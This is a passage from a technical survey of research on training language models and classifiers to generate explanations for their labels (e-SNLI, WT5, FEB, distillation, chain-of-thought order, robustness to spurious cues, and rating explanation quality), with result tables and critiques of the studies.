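These two versions got 90.7 and 90.9 percent of SNLI test labels right. An ordinary RoBERTa classifier, which read only the pair, got 91.5 percent, so making the label depend on the explanations lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. When RoBERTa read only the explanations, accuracy fell further, to between 84.1 and 88.1 percent, depending on how it combined them.

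In NILE, RoBERTa can still predict the label without using the content of the explanation. It can identify an entailment explanation from its phrasing, then predict from the pair alone whether entailment holds. Kumar and Talukdar added wrong explanations to the training data to prevent this. For a pair labelled "entailment", RoBERTa was trained to score the generated explanation above entailment explanations written for other pairs.

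They checked the result by replacing the explanations with randomly chosen ones for the same label. Without the extra training data, accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.6 percent to between 88.1 and 89.6 percent in the two versions, because the classifier had relied on the explanations' phrasing rather than their content. With the extra data, accuracy fell from about 91 percent to 35.3 and 31.6 percent, roughly the level of random guessing.

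A more common test is to remove the pair and check whether the explanations alone still give the right label. The classifiers without the extra training scored 69 and 75 percent on this test, and those with it scored 46 and 41 percent. Judged by this test, the classifiers that ignored the content would wrongly have looked more faithful.

The shuffling test is also limited because it closely resembles the extra training. RoBERTa may have learned to detect whether an explanation and a pair share a subject, so that a sentence about a dog doesn't match a pair about a plane. That would produce the same collapse even if RoBERTa had not learned to tell good arguments from bad ones. A harder test would use false explanations about the same subject as the pair.

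### Chain-of-thought prompting

In chain-of-thought prompting, a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Siegel and colleagues trace this to the explain-then-predict design of Camburu and colleagues. The probabilities are those of ST-RE, *p*(*e* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *e*), but one model does both steps. That model has also learned to answer questions, so it avoids the disadvantage of a generator with no label training. But because it still has access to the input, it can still answer without relying on its reasoning.

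Siegel and colleagues found that models assign more extreme probabilities to labels when the explanation comes first, as one would expect if the explanation usually makes the answer clear before the model writes the label. But the model may have chosen that answer before it began explaining, which is the same objection Kumar and Talukdar raised against pipelines.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tested when a model's answer stops changing by cutting off its reasoning after each sentence and making it answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, an open reasoning model with about 4 billion parameters, the answer changed in only 32 percent of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, mathematics and choosing a software tool, and the choice of tool almost never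 changed.

For most of these queries, then, the written reasoning didn't change the answer the model would have given without it. Some of that reasoning may still have been a real check that confirmed the first answer. But in the other 32 percent, the answer changed during the reasoning, whereas an explanation written after the label can't change the label.

### Which order labels text more accurately?

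Chain-of-thought prompting became popular because it helps with problems that take several steps, but many classification tasks don't. *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis* (Zheng, Zhao and Li, 2025) found that it made very little difference to sentiment labels. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) tested seven reasoning strategies with ten language models on five text classification datasets. Reasoning did not help in every case, and its effect depended on how subjective the task was.

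Neither result isolates the effect of order, because a model that answers directly writes no explanation. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked models for a label and for passages copied from the document as evidence, in both orders. They used 300 examples from each of five datasets, including MultiRC, personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, and health claims.

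GPT-4 was more accurate with the label first on four of the five datasets, by 3.6 to 5.2 points, and less accurate by 1.8 points on the other. Three of these differences were statistically significant, all in favour of putting the label first. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no significant difference on any of the five. Both models are now old, and copying passages gives a model less room to reason than writing free text does, so this is weak evidence about current models that write long chains of thought.

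Fine-tuning produced a larger effect. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to read a patient's medical history as text and predict whether the patient would develop dementia within five years. A language model wrote the training explanations from the history and the correct label. The scores below are ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who developed dementia above a random one who didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

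| Training target | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Explanation, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then the same explanation | 0.814 | 0.788 |

The explanations were identical in the last two rows, so the order must account for the difference. Bad explanations are also an unlikely cause, because a clinical expert rated a sample of them as accurate and true to the records. The advantage of label-first training over labels alone is small and could be chance, since the test set had only 853 people. The loss from putting the explanation first is less likely to be chance, because in a sweep of 504 training and decoding set-ups, models that explained first averaged about 0.60, compared with 0.73 for models that gave only a label.

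Su and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mismatch between training and use. During training, the label follows an explanation written by someone who already knew the answer, so the model learns to rely on the explanation. In use, the label follows the model's own explanation, which may support the wrong label. WT5 also has a mismatch, because it sees gold labels in training and predicted labels in use, but this can harm only the explanation, since the model writes the label first.

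The e-SNLI annotators also knew the gold label when they wrote their explanations. A developer who fine-tunes a model to produce such explanations before the label should expect the same problem, though it may be milder where the label is easy to infer from the text. Reasoning that a model produces without being told the answer doesn't have this defect, so the result doesn't count against chain-of-thought prompting.

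## How few human explanations are enough?

Most of the fine-tuned models described so far had an explanation for every training example. Collecting that many is expensive, and e-SNLI took about 6,300 workers. WT5's format lets a developer use fewer, because the same training set can mix labelled examples with and without explanations. The prefix "explain" marks those that have them.

The "explain" prefix is essential when explanations are rare. Suppose that only 100 of e-SNLI's 549,000 training examples had explanations and nothing in the input marked them. Only about one example in 5,500 would continue past the label, so the model would learn to stop there, and greedy decoding would almost never produce an explanation. With the prefix, the model can learn to continue only when the input begins with "explain". At test time, the developer adds "explain" to the start of every input, and the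 model generates explanations even though most of its training examples had only labels.

### Removing explanations from WT5's training data

To test how few human explanations WT5-11B needs, Narang and colleagues deleted most of them from each dataset and kept all the labels. They then trained the model and scored it on the validation examples.

On e-SNLI, label accuracy stayed about the same and BLEU fell gradually as the number of explanations shrank. With only 100 explanations, BLEU was still above 27.6, the best earlier result, which Camburu and colleagues reached with the full training set. The comparison is a little loose, because the earlier score comes from the test set and WT5-11B is a far larger network with far more initial training. The drop in BLEU shows that the other 548,900 explanations helped, at least in matching the annotators' wording.

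e-SNLI is probably an easy case. Its explanations largely follow 28 templates, and 100 examples can cover the common ones. T5's initial training also included labelled NLI datasets, as Yang and colleagues point out, so the model mostly had to learn how to phrase a reason.

On CoS-E, accuracy and BLEU stayed flat as the number of training explanations fell to 100. This is weak evidence that 100 are enough, because BLEU was only about 5 with the full training set and had little room to fall. Narang and colleagues also read the explanations from the model trained on 100 and found them about as good as those from the model trained on the full set, but raters had accepted only 30 percent of the full-set model's explanations.

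The model needed many more examples when the explanations were copied passages. On Movie Reviews, training with 1,000 of the 1,600 explanations gave a reasonable token F1, but the score dropped to nearly zero as the number approached 100. On MultiRC, the model did reasonably well with 10,000 of about 25,000 explanations and scored 0 with fewer.

Narang and colleagues suggest that generating many passages takes more supervision than generating one sentence. For a film review, the model has to learn to copy passages word for word, and to choose which ones and how many. The proportion of explained examples can't be the reason Movie Reviews needs more explanations, since 100 explanations cover 6 percent of its examples and only 0.02 percent of those in e-SNLI.

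The scoring may also exaggerate the difference. BLEU gives partial credit to a sentence that shares some phrases with the annotator's. The program that locates WT5's passages ignores any passage that doesn't occur in the input, so a model that found the right passage but misquoted one word would get no credit. A model that wrote no explanations at all would also score exactly 0.

### When labels are scarce too

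WT5 had hundreds of thousands of labels in the e-SNLI experiment, but a developer starting on a new task may have only a few dozen examples of any kind. Marasović and colleagues built the Few Explanations Benchmark (FEB) for this situation. Each model learns from 48 examples, each with a label and an explanation.

FEB has four tasks: e-SNLI, ECQA, ComVE and SBIC. ECQA is a more careful set of explanations for CommonsenseQA than CoS-E, which the researchers left out because it was too noisy. In ComVE, the model picks the more nonsensical of two sentences, and in SBIC it decides whether a social media post is offensive. Results from 48 training examples depend heavily on which examples are chosen, so the researchers averaged results over 60 random training sets for each task.

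They fine-tuned models in three sizes, using T5 for e-SNLI and UnifiedQA for the other tasks. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, they put 28 to 45 of the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Three raters then judged whether each explanation justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 100, "weak yes" as 67, "weak no" as 33 and "no" as 0.

| Source of explanations | Parameters | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE | SBIC | Average |
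|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 220 million | 16.7 | 25.5 | 13.8 | 58.0 | 28.5 |
| Large | 770 million | 32.7 | 30.3 | 25.6 | 61.8 | 37.6 |
| 3B | 2.8 billion | 41.6 | 34.2 | 33.4 | 64.2 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 42.4 | 45.1 | 42.2 | 72.7 | 50.6 |
| People | n/a | 77.4 | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.8 | 76.3 |

Larger models wrote more plausible explanations on every task, but GPT-3 still averaged 25.7 points below people. (The paper's conclusion gives the gap as 27.7, which doesn't match its own results.)

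The SBIC scores overstate how well models explain posts, because every inoffensive post has the same explanation, "This post does not imply anything offensive", which a model can memorize. On offensive posts alone, GPT-3 scored 52.6 and people scored 64.9. On e-SNLI, entailment was the hardest label to explain. No model scored above 27.3, while people scored 63.5.

More accurate labels didn't always come with better explanations. The 3B models labelled more accurately than GPT-3 on three of the four tasks (87.4 percent against 65.4 percent on e-SNLI), yet raters found GPT-3's explanations more plausible on all four. However, raters saw only explanations of correct labels, so the table excludes GPT-3's explanations for the labels it got wrong, about a third of them on e-SNLI.

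### ZARA: a model that adds to its own training set

In *ZARA*, Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the small FEB models through self-training, in which a model produces extra training examples for itself. It is hard to choose which of these examples to trust. When people rated the explanations of a model trained on 48 examples, those rated plausible came with correct labels much more often than those rated implausible. A program that could detect plausible explanations would therefore also find correct labels.

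Chen and colleagues used existing NLI models as that program. They fine-tuned a model on the 48 examples and had it label and explain several hundred new inputs. Then they turned each output into a premise and a hypothesis, using a rule they wrote for the task. In one ComVE example, the model picks "i drove my computer to the gas station" as the nonsensical sentence and gives the reason "you can't drive a computer". The reason becomes the premise and the sentence the hypothesis. If the explanation is good, the two should contradict each other.

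Three NLI models scored each pair, and the researchers averaged the scores. They added the highest-scoring examples, which nobody had to label or explain, to the original 48 and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the larger set.

Label accuracy rose by 4.7 to 6.8 points on ComVE, 3.6 to 5.4 on SBIC and 1.2 to 3.0 on e-SNLI, depending on model size. On ECQA it rose by 4.1 points for the largest model, hardly changed for the middle one and fell by 1.9 for the smallest. The e-SNLI gain relied on far more than 48 examples, because the NLI models that did the checking had learned the same task from a very large labelled dataset.

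The explanations themselves seem to have improved very little, and almost all of the reported gain in their quality comes from the model predicting more labels correctly. Chen and colleagues measured quality with BERTScore, which compares a generated explanation with a human one by the meaning of their words. FEB sets the score to zero whenever the label is wrong, so average BERTScore rises with accuracy even if the explanations don't improve. Dividing it by accuracy gives the average for correctly labelled examples. That average rose from 0.906 to 0.912 for the smallest model on ComVE and fell from 0.895 to 0.889 for the largest model on ECQA.

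### GPT-3 as a writer of explanations

A large model can also write the explanations that a smaller one learns from. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) compared GPT-3's explanations with those of crowdworkers. They prompted GPT-3 with 8 to 24 explained examples and had it explain a new example, given its gold label. Crowdworkers then compared the result with the explanation in the dataset, without having to agree on a winner.

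The first prompts used explanations from the datasets. For the next round, the researchers wrote 115 explanations and drew the prompt examples from those. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that GPT-3's explanation won, followed by the percentage that the dataset's explanation won. The rest were ties.

| Dataset | Examples from the dataset | Examples by the researchers | Researchers' examples, with filter |
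|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 / 20.3 | 78.9 / 7.2 | 93.5 / 2.9 |
| ECQA | 34.4 / 52.7 | 45.7 / 44.5 | 70.1 / 19.9 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 / 63.6 | 40.7 / 49.6 | 43.2 / 49.9 |

About a hundred careful explanations were thus more useful in a prompt than examples from a crowdsourced set of thousands. Bad examples visibly worsened the output. With CoS-E explanations in the prompt, GPT-3 even reproduced the misspelled phrase "rivers flow trough valleys".

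GPT-3 was still unreliable. All three raters accepted its explanation for only 46.3 percent of the CommonsenseQA questions and 31.5 percent of the SNLI pairs. But when the researchers had it write four more explanations for each example, at least one of the five was acceptable to all three raters for 79.5 percent of the questions and 51.2 percent of the pairs, so the researchers needed a way to select the acceptable ones.

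They therefore trained a filter. Crowdworkers judged about 6,200 explanations per task as acceptable or not, with three workers judging each one. The researchers then fine-tuned a text-to-text model on most of these judgments to predict whether an explanation is acceptable, given the input and the gold label. The probability the model assigns to "acceptable" is the acceptability score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

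On CommonsenseQA, all three raters accepted the filter's chosen explanation for 59.9 percent of questions, compared with 52.0 percent for GPT-3's highest-probability explanation. On SNLI, the figures were 38.7 and 32.0 percent. A filter that saw only the explanation did clearly worse on both tasks, so the full filter had learned something about whether an explanation fits its example, as well as whether it is grammatical. Yang and colleagues later used the acceptability score to clean up human data, removing e-SNLI examples with a score below 0.3 before training.

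This approach requires less writing, but training the filter still took about 19,000 human judgments per task. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that judging explanations is cheaper and easier to check than writing them, and they got similar results when they trained the filter with one judgment per explanation instead of three.

The researchers also warn that GPT-3 could explain answers it had not chosen about as well as those it had. Its explanations therefore don't show how it reached its answers, and the researchers advise against using them in real applications. As training data, the explanations are no worse than human ones in this respect, because annotators also start from the gold label.

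### Distilling Step-by-Step

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) needed only about ten human explanations per task in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*. They put these in a prompt for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, which wrote an explanation and a label for each training input. They then trained T5 on PaLM's explanations and either human labels or PaLM's own.

Training follows the MT-RE design, with one prefix for the label and another for the explanation. The loss is again a weighted sum of the label loss and the explanation loss. A developer who wants only labels can skip generating the explanations to save time.

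With this method, T5-Base labelled e-SNLI more accurately after training on 12.5 percent of the examples than after training on all of them with labels alone. Using all the examples in each dataset, the method raised accuracy over label-only training from 88.4 to 89.5 percent on e-SNLI and from 43.6 to 49.6 percent on ANLI, a harder NLI dataset.

Hsieh and colleagues also trained T5 to write the explanation and the label as one text. Its accuracy was 88.9 percent on e-SNLI and 43.5 percent on ANLI, about the same as when it was trained on labels alone. They take this as support for separate prefixes. But the single text also put the explanation first, and Su and colleagues found that this order alone can lower accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prefixes.

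All of these results are for label prediction. Hsieh and colleagues don't report whether T5's own explanations were any good, so their experiments can't show how many human explanations a model needs to explain well.

### Small classifiers and large teachers in 2025 and 2026

Current large models can write training explanations without any human examples. In *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to think step by step. They trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters both to classify the input through one output layer and to reproduce Gemini's reasoning through another. After training, they used only the classification layer, so the classifier labels text about a hundred times faster than the same model does when it writes out its reasoning.

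Training with explanations raised average scores on seven language tasks by 0.65 to 5.47 percent compared with training on labels alone. The content of the explanations mattered, since pairing inputs with explanations of other inputs lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average from 81.6 to 65.1. The researchers trained each version only once, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

*ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a simpler method for detecting toxic messages. During training, the classifier receives each message together with an explanation from a 14-billion-parameter model. In use, it receives only the message, a mismatch the paper acknowledges.

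Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) avoided that mismatch in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* by supplying explanations at test time too, which requires running a large model for every input. They fine-tuned four small classifiers on 840 examples from e-SNLI and on 750 health claims. On e-SNLI, GPT-4o mini's explanations raised accuracy by up to 19 points, compared with 29 for human explanations. On the health claims, model-written explanations did slightly better than human ones.

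The e-SNLI comparison unfairly favors the human explanations. Dhaini and colleagues told the language models not to hint at the label, while the human explanations in e-SNLI nearly always reveal it. Much of the human advantage there probably comes from the classifier picking up the label from the explanation.

A large teacher can also help with copied passages, for which WT5 needed so many human examples. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) trained a small model to select the parts of a text that support its label, guided by a larger model's selections and predictions. This made the small model's labels more accurate on film reviews. However, the training only requires the selections to support the prediction, not to resemble the passages a person would highlight.

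More model-written explanations are not always better. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to write explanations for 18 datasets, with 20,000 training examples each, and kept only those that led to the right answer. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B to write the explanation before the answer. Compared with training on answers alone, this raised accuracy by more than 40 points on the mathematics datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets. Accuracy tended to fall most on easier tasks.

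Explanations may need to be consistent as well as correct. In *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a large model often explains similar problems in very different ways, which makes its explanations harder to learn from. When they made it follow a small set of reusable reasoning patterns, the student models trained on its explanations reached the highest average accuracy of the methods compared. The tasks were mathematics and common sense, but consistency may also have helped WT5 learn from so few e-SNLI examples, since the annotators used templates.

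Most of these studies use explanations to get better labels, and several of the finished classifiers output no explanation. *Take It Easy* (2024) is closer to WT5's original experiment, since it covers a fact-checking task with many labels and few explanations. The model first learns to label claims, then in a second step learns to give both a label and an explanation, from only 64 examples that a large model has explained. Its labels were about as accurate as those of a model that had the full set of explanations in the second step, and much more accurate than those of a model that learned both tasks at once.

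The version trained on GPT-3.5's explanations scored higher on automatic measures of explanation quality than the one trained on GPT-4's. The latter wrote explanations almost twice as long, and the paper suggests that the extra detail left more room for errors.

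## Does learning to explain make the classifier more accurate or robust?

A network can learn more from an explanation than from a label. The label "contradiction" only picks one of three answers, while the explanation that someone holding a stick is not empty-handed also identifies which part of the premise conflicts with the hypothesis. A network that learns to write such sentences might need fewer examples or learn to use the evidence a person would use.

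Learning to explain may reduce accuracy, because much of the network's training goes into reproducing the annotators' wording. Rajani and colleagues note that accuracy fell in the e-SNLI experiments of Camburu and colleagues. The drop was a little under one percentage point when the network labelled first and explained afterwards, and about two points larger when it explained first and chose the label from the explanation alone.

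### Accuracy on ordinary test examples

Rajani and colleagues used BERT to answer CommonsenseQA questions, and generated explanations seemed to help it a great deal on the first version of the dataset but not on the harder one. On the first version's validation questions, BERT got 63.8 percent right by itself and 72.6 percent right when it also read generated explanations. With human explanations in training and none in testing, it got 65.5 percent, a gain that could easily be chance with 950 questions. On the harder version, BERT scored 56.7 percent by itself, 55.7 percent with generated explanations and 58.2 percent with human explanations in training only.

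Accuracy on the first version rose to 89.8 percent when BERT read human explanations during both training and testing, but 58 percent of those explanations contain the answer.

Hase and colleagues rebuilt this design from GPT-2 and BERT, and their version, ST-RE, was less accurate than BERT alone. It correctly answered 63.2 percent of the validation questions in the first version of the dataset, compared with 67.9 percent for BERT. Their plain BERT also scored four points higher than the one Rajani and colleagues used, so part of the original gain may have come from a weak baseline.

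They also compared all four designs with a T5-Base model that only predicts labels. The table gives accuracy in percent. They didn't train the two ST designs on all of SNLI.

| Design | SNLI, 10% of training data | SNLI, all training data | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.14 | 91.01 | 68.84 |
| MT-RE | 88.44 | 91.14 | 69.26 |
| MT-RA | 87.98 | 91.20 | 68.95 |
| ST-RE | 87.67 | n/a | 66.74 |
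| ST-RA | 87.69 | n/a | 68.84 |

The largest changes were losses of 0.47 points on SNLI and 2.10 points on CommonsenseQA, both for ST-RE, and neither was statistically significant (*p* = 0.31 and 0.33). The SNLI result is more informative because its test set has almost 10,000 pairs. On CommonsenseQA, each accuracy has a margin of error of about three points, so the experiment could have missed a real effect of two or three points.

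WT5-11B's results also suggest that explaining makes little difference. On MultiRC it scored one point below the previous best, set by T5-11B, which is the same network trained without explanations. The previous best on CoS-E came from a different network, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of explaining. On e-SNLI, accuracy barely changed when Narang and colleagues removed nearly all the explanations from the training set, which suggests that the explanations had neither helped nor harmed it much.

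### Spurious cues

Ordinary test accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on spurious cues, which are shortcuts such as the word "sleeping" in SNLI. A classifier that has learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction will output "contradiction" for the premise "The beach is empty" and the hypothesis "Nobody is on the beach", although the premise entails the hypothesis. It will still do well on the ordinary test set, because "nobody" mostly appears in contradictions there.

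In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) found 3,496 features in SNLI's training set that correlate significantly with a label. "No" and "cat" correlate with contradiction, "outdoors" with entailment and "for" with neutral. The strongest cue is word overlap. If at least 80 percent of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, the label is usually entailment.

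A good explanation of the beach example has to mention that the beach is empty. So training a network on explanations might teach it to use the relevant evidence and make it more robust, meaning that it stays accurate when the cues are misleading.

### Small gains when data are scarce

Ross and colleagues tested this with two sizes each of T5, GPT-2 and BART, another text-to-text model, ranging from 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained on 1,000 to 100,000 SNLI examples, or on 1,000 to 7,598 CommonsenseQA questions with explanations from ECQA. The models wrote the label before the explanation, as WT5 does. Each example appeared twice in training, once with its explanation and once with only its label, because early trials without the label-only copies gave worse results. The researchers averaged results over 5 random seeds for SNLI and 10 for CommonsenseQA, and trained more than 700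 models in all.

One of their tests used 333 SNLI pairs in which the cues point to a wrong label. The table shows results after training on 1,000 examples. The first number in each group is the label-only model's accuracy, and the other two are changes from it in percentage points. For the shuffled version, the researchers paired each training example with another example's explanation.

| Model | All test pairs: labels only | With explanations | With shuffled explanations | Misleading cues: labels only | With explanations | With shuffled explanations |
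|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Base | 75.4 | +0.2 | −4.7 | 56.9 | +1.4 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 66.4 | +1.1 | −2.0 | 47.6 | +3.6 | 0.0 |
| BART-Large | 84.6 | +1.1 | −0.6 | 73.8 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| T5-Large | 84.0 | +0.3 | −0.7 | 75.5 | −0.4 | −2.6 |

The gains are small. BART-Base's 1.4-point gain amounts to about five more correct pairs. But every model did worse with shuffled explanations than with real ones, so the benefit can't come merely from generating extra text.

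With more training data, explanations began to make BART-Base and both GPT-2 models, but not BART-Large, less accurate on the pairs with misleading cues and on SNLI test pairs that a classifier reading only the hypothesis had got wrong. Explanations also lowered both T5 models' scores on HANS, a test of reliance on word overlap and similar shortcuts, at every training size. But with 5,000 or more examples, they narrowed T5-Large's gap between pairs with helpful cues and pairs with misleading ones.

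On CommonsenseQA, nearly all the gains on questions with misleading cues were about the size of their standard errors. The kind of explanation mattered more. ECQA has separate explanations of why the right answer is right and why the other choices are wrong. With 1,000 examples, explanations of the right answer raised BART-Large's accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of the wrong choices lowered it by 4.1. Explanations of the wrong choices are about twice as long, but cutting them to the same maximum length didn't help. They were also less useful for the other three models tested this way.

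### Large gains on adversarial tests

A year later, Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, reported far larger benefits. They trained six models, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, on a third of e-SNLI and ANLI. The models output yes or no, then the label and the reason, as in "No it is neutral because…".

The table gives accuracy without explanations, then with them. SNLI-Hard is the set of test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Over three rounds, ANLI annotators deliberately wrote examples that an existing model would mislabel. The edited pairs are SNLI pairs that people changed just enough to alter the label. The HANS column covers hypotheses that repeat a run of words from the premise, such as "The judge sang" for the premise "The nurse near the judge sang".

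| Model | SNLI | SNLI-Hard | ANLI, round 3 | Edited pairs | HANS, repeated run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small (60M) | 82.4 → 88.8 | 68.5 → 82.2 | 40.4 → 59.1 | 66.3 → 81.1 | 2.2 → 0.0 |
| BART-Base (125M) | 88.7 → 92.1 | 78.1 → 84.3 | 40.9 → 54.0 | 71.3 → 81.3 | 43.2 → 54.1 |
| BART-Large (400M) | 90.4 → 93.8 | 81.5 → 84.9 | 46.5 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 82.3 | 27.3 → 63.7 |
| T5-Large (770M) | 90.9 → 94.4 | 82.1 → 88.7 | 49.4 → 68.0 | 77.1 → 87.3 | 35.6 → 27.6 |
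| T5-3B | 91.7 → 95.1 | 84.0 → 89.7 | 57.9 → 74.8 | 79.3 → 88.3 | 46.3 → 30.3 |
| T0 (11B) | 91.0 → 91.9 | 83.0 → 84.5 | 55.0 → 59.9 | 77.2 → 78.3 | 20.5 → 37.9 |

T0 is T5 trained further on many prompted tasks. Because of memory limits, the researchers trained T0 with a quarter of the usual batch size, which may be why it did worse than T5-3B. HANS is the only test where explanations often hurt. All three T5 models got worse on examples with repeated runs of words, while T0 and both BART models improved.

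Kavumba and colleagues conclude that explaining its predictions stops a model from using spurious cues. Their main evidence is an experiment in which T0 was given only the hypothesis, without the premise. The label-only version got 63.7 percent right, which it could do only by using cues, while the version that also gave explanations got 33.1 percent, no better than guessing.

That drop may also have happened because the model failed to learn to write explanations without the premise, since explanations in e-SNLI usually refer to both sentences. Training did fail in a related experiment, where the researchers replaced the explanations with random words and accuracy fell to zero. Guessing among the three labels would give about a third correct, so the model had probably stopped producing usable labels.

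The researchers also calculated how strongly words in the hypothesis are associated with words in the output. The association between "frowning" and "contradiction" disappeared once the output included an explanation. But this calculation uses the training text, not the model's predictions. Adding an explanation after the label doesn't change how often "frowning" occurs with "contradiction", so a model could still learn to predict one from the other.

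### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies conflict on BART-Base. Both tested it on the SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Ross and colleagues found that explanations lowered its accuracy once training data were plentiful, while Kavumba and colleagues found that they raised it by 6.2 points after training on about 180,000 e-SNLI examples, plus ANLI. Neither the amount of data nor the size of the model can explain the disagreement.

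The output format accounts for at most some of the gain. In a separate test with T0, putting the yes-or-no answer first added 1.2 points without explanations and 0.7 with them. Adding ANLI to the training data may also have contributed, because its examples were hard for models that relied on cues.

The gains that Kavumba and colleagues report are also hard to reconcile with other results on SNLI. Their T5-3B scored 95.1 percent with explanations, while WT5-11B, which is almost four times as large and was trained on all of e-SNLI, scored 92.3. Hase and colleagues found gains of 0.2 points or less on the full dataset. The smaller effects that Ross and colleagues found are therefore probably a better guide for developers.

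### Explanations in the prompt

A developer can also put explanations in a prompt without training the model on them. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from different sources in prompts for GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt had six solved examples, chosen from those the model got wrong without examples. All the explanations, including the model's own, justified the gold label.

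The table shows average accuracy over the four models, in percent. In the last column, the prompt contained no examples and instructed the models to think step by step.

| Task | Examples without explanations | Model's own | GPT-4o-mini's | o3-mini's | People's | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1 | 75.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 77.3 | 75.6 |
| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 60.8 | 72.6 | 59.1 |
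| Sarcasm | 58.7 | 55.6 | 80.1 | 81.4 | n/a | 75.2 |
| True/false logic | 67.1 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.6 | n/a | 80.6 |
| Causal judgment | 61.9 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.4 | n/a | 64.8 |
| School mathematics | 72.4 | 69.0 | 76.8 | 76.5 | n/a | 80.9 |

Explanations from GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini raised accuracy by more than 20 points on sarcasm and logic. On ECQA and e-SNLI, explanations from any source raised accuracy by less than one point, if at all, and o3-mini's lowered it by 11.6 points on e-SNLI. Each task had only 168 to 310 examples, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

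Much of the gain on sarcasm and logic probably comes from putting the explanation before the answer. The solved examples use this order, which encourages the model to reason first, and step-by-step prompting also did well on both tasks. The models' own explanations may have done worse partly because the instructions used with them asked for the answer first.

The content of the explanations still matters. When Dhaini and colleagues paired the solved examples with explanations from a different dataset, accuracy averaged 7.5 points lower than with matching explanations.

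More faithful explanations improved accuracy very little. The researchers scored the models' own explanations with two automatic measures of faithfulness. Both involve rewriting an explanation to support another answer and checking whether the model changes its answer too. Choosing the highest-scoring explanations instead of random ones raised accuracy by 1.0 point with one measure and 0.9 with the other. Choosing the lowest-scoring ones reduced it by 3.5 and 4.1 points.

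A few extreme results account for most of those losses. About two-thirds of the 3.5-point loss comes from Llama-8B on ECQA, where accuracy fell by 55 points. The 4.1-point loss comes entirely from mathematics. On the other five tasks, the explanations that the second measure scored as least faithful raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points. The two measures also gave conflicting faithfulness labels to roughly half of the explanations, as often as random labels would. This evidence is too weak to show that faithful explanations make better examples.

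### Data, model size and task

The amount of labelled data seems to matter most when a model labels first and explains afterwards. A good explanation can add information that 1,000 labelled examples don't provide, but hundreds of thousands of labels are usually enough on their own. Hsieh and colleagues still found a small gain from explanations on all of e-SNLI, but their T5 trained with explanations was less accurate than Hase and colleagues' T5-Base trained on labels alone. The two groups may have started from different versions of T5.

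The benefit of learning to explain does not vary consistently with model size. Ross and colleagues generally found that the larger model in each family benefited more. Kavumba and colleagues found that the gain on SNLI fell from 6.4 points for T5-Small to 3.4 for T5-3B. Dhaini and colleagues also found larger gains for smaller models, though all four of their models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards.

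The task matters most when the model explains before it answers. Evaluating a logical expression takes several steps, while classifying many e-SNLI pairs takes only one.

A developer who wants explanations should therefore also train a label-only version of the classifier and compare the two, including on examples with misleading cues. Ordinary test accuracy is not enough, because in Ross and colleagues' NLI experiments, changes in test accuracy and changes in robustness had a correlation as weak as 0.50 on some measures.

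## How is explanation quality rated, and do well-rated explanations help people?

Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people about an explanation, but their questions differ. Narang and colleagues asked only whether the explanation supported the label. Hase and colleagues told Mechanical Turk workers that other people had answered some questions, then asked them to rate each explanation from 1 to 5 on the question "Does this explanation tell me why they picked their answer?" Workers were to judge how well the explanation supported the answer, even if it was not literally true, and to give low ratings to explanations that contradicted the answer, were irrelevant, or only repeated the question or the answer.

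A single score doesn't show what is wrong with a bad explanation. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, asked five yes-or-no questions instead: whether the explanation is a well-formed sentence, supports the label, is factually correct, gives valid reasoning, and adds new information.

In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) also use yes-or-no questions, but in a fixed order. An explanation first needs an action (such as choosing an answer) and a reason for it. Then it has to pass six checks on its language and content, including grammar, conciseness and coherence. If it also offers evidence, the rater judges whether the evidence is plausible. The researchers left out faithfulness, which they call fidelity, because it concerns a model's inner workings.

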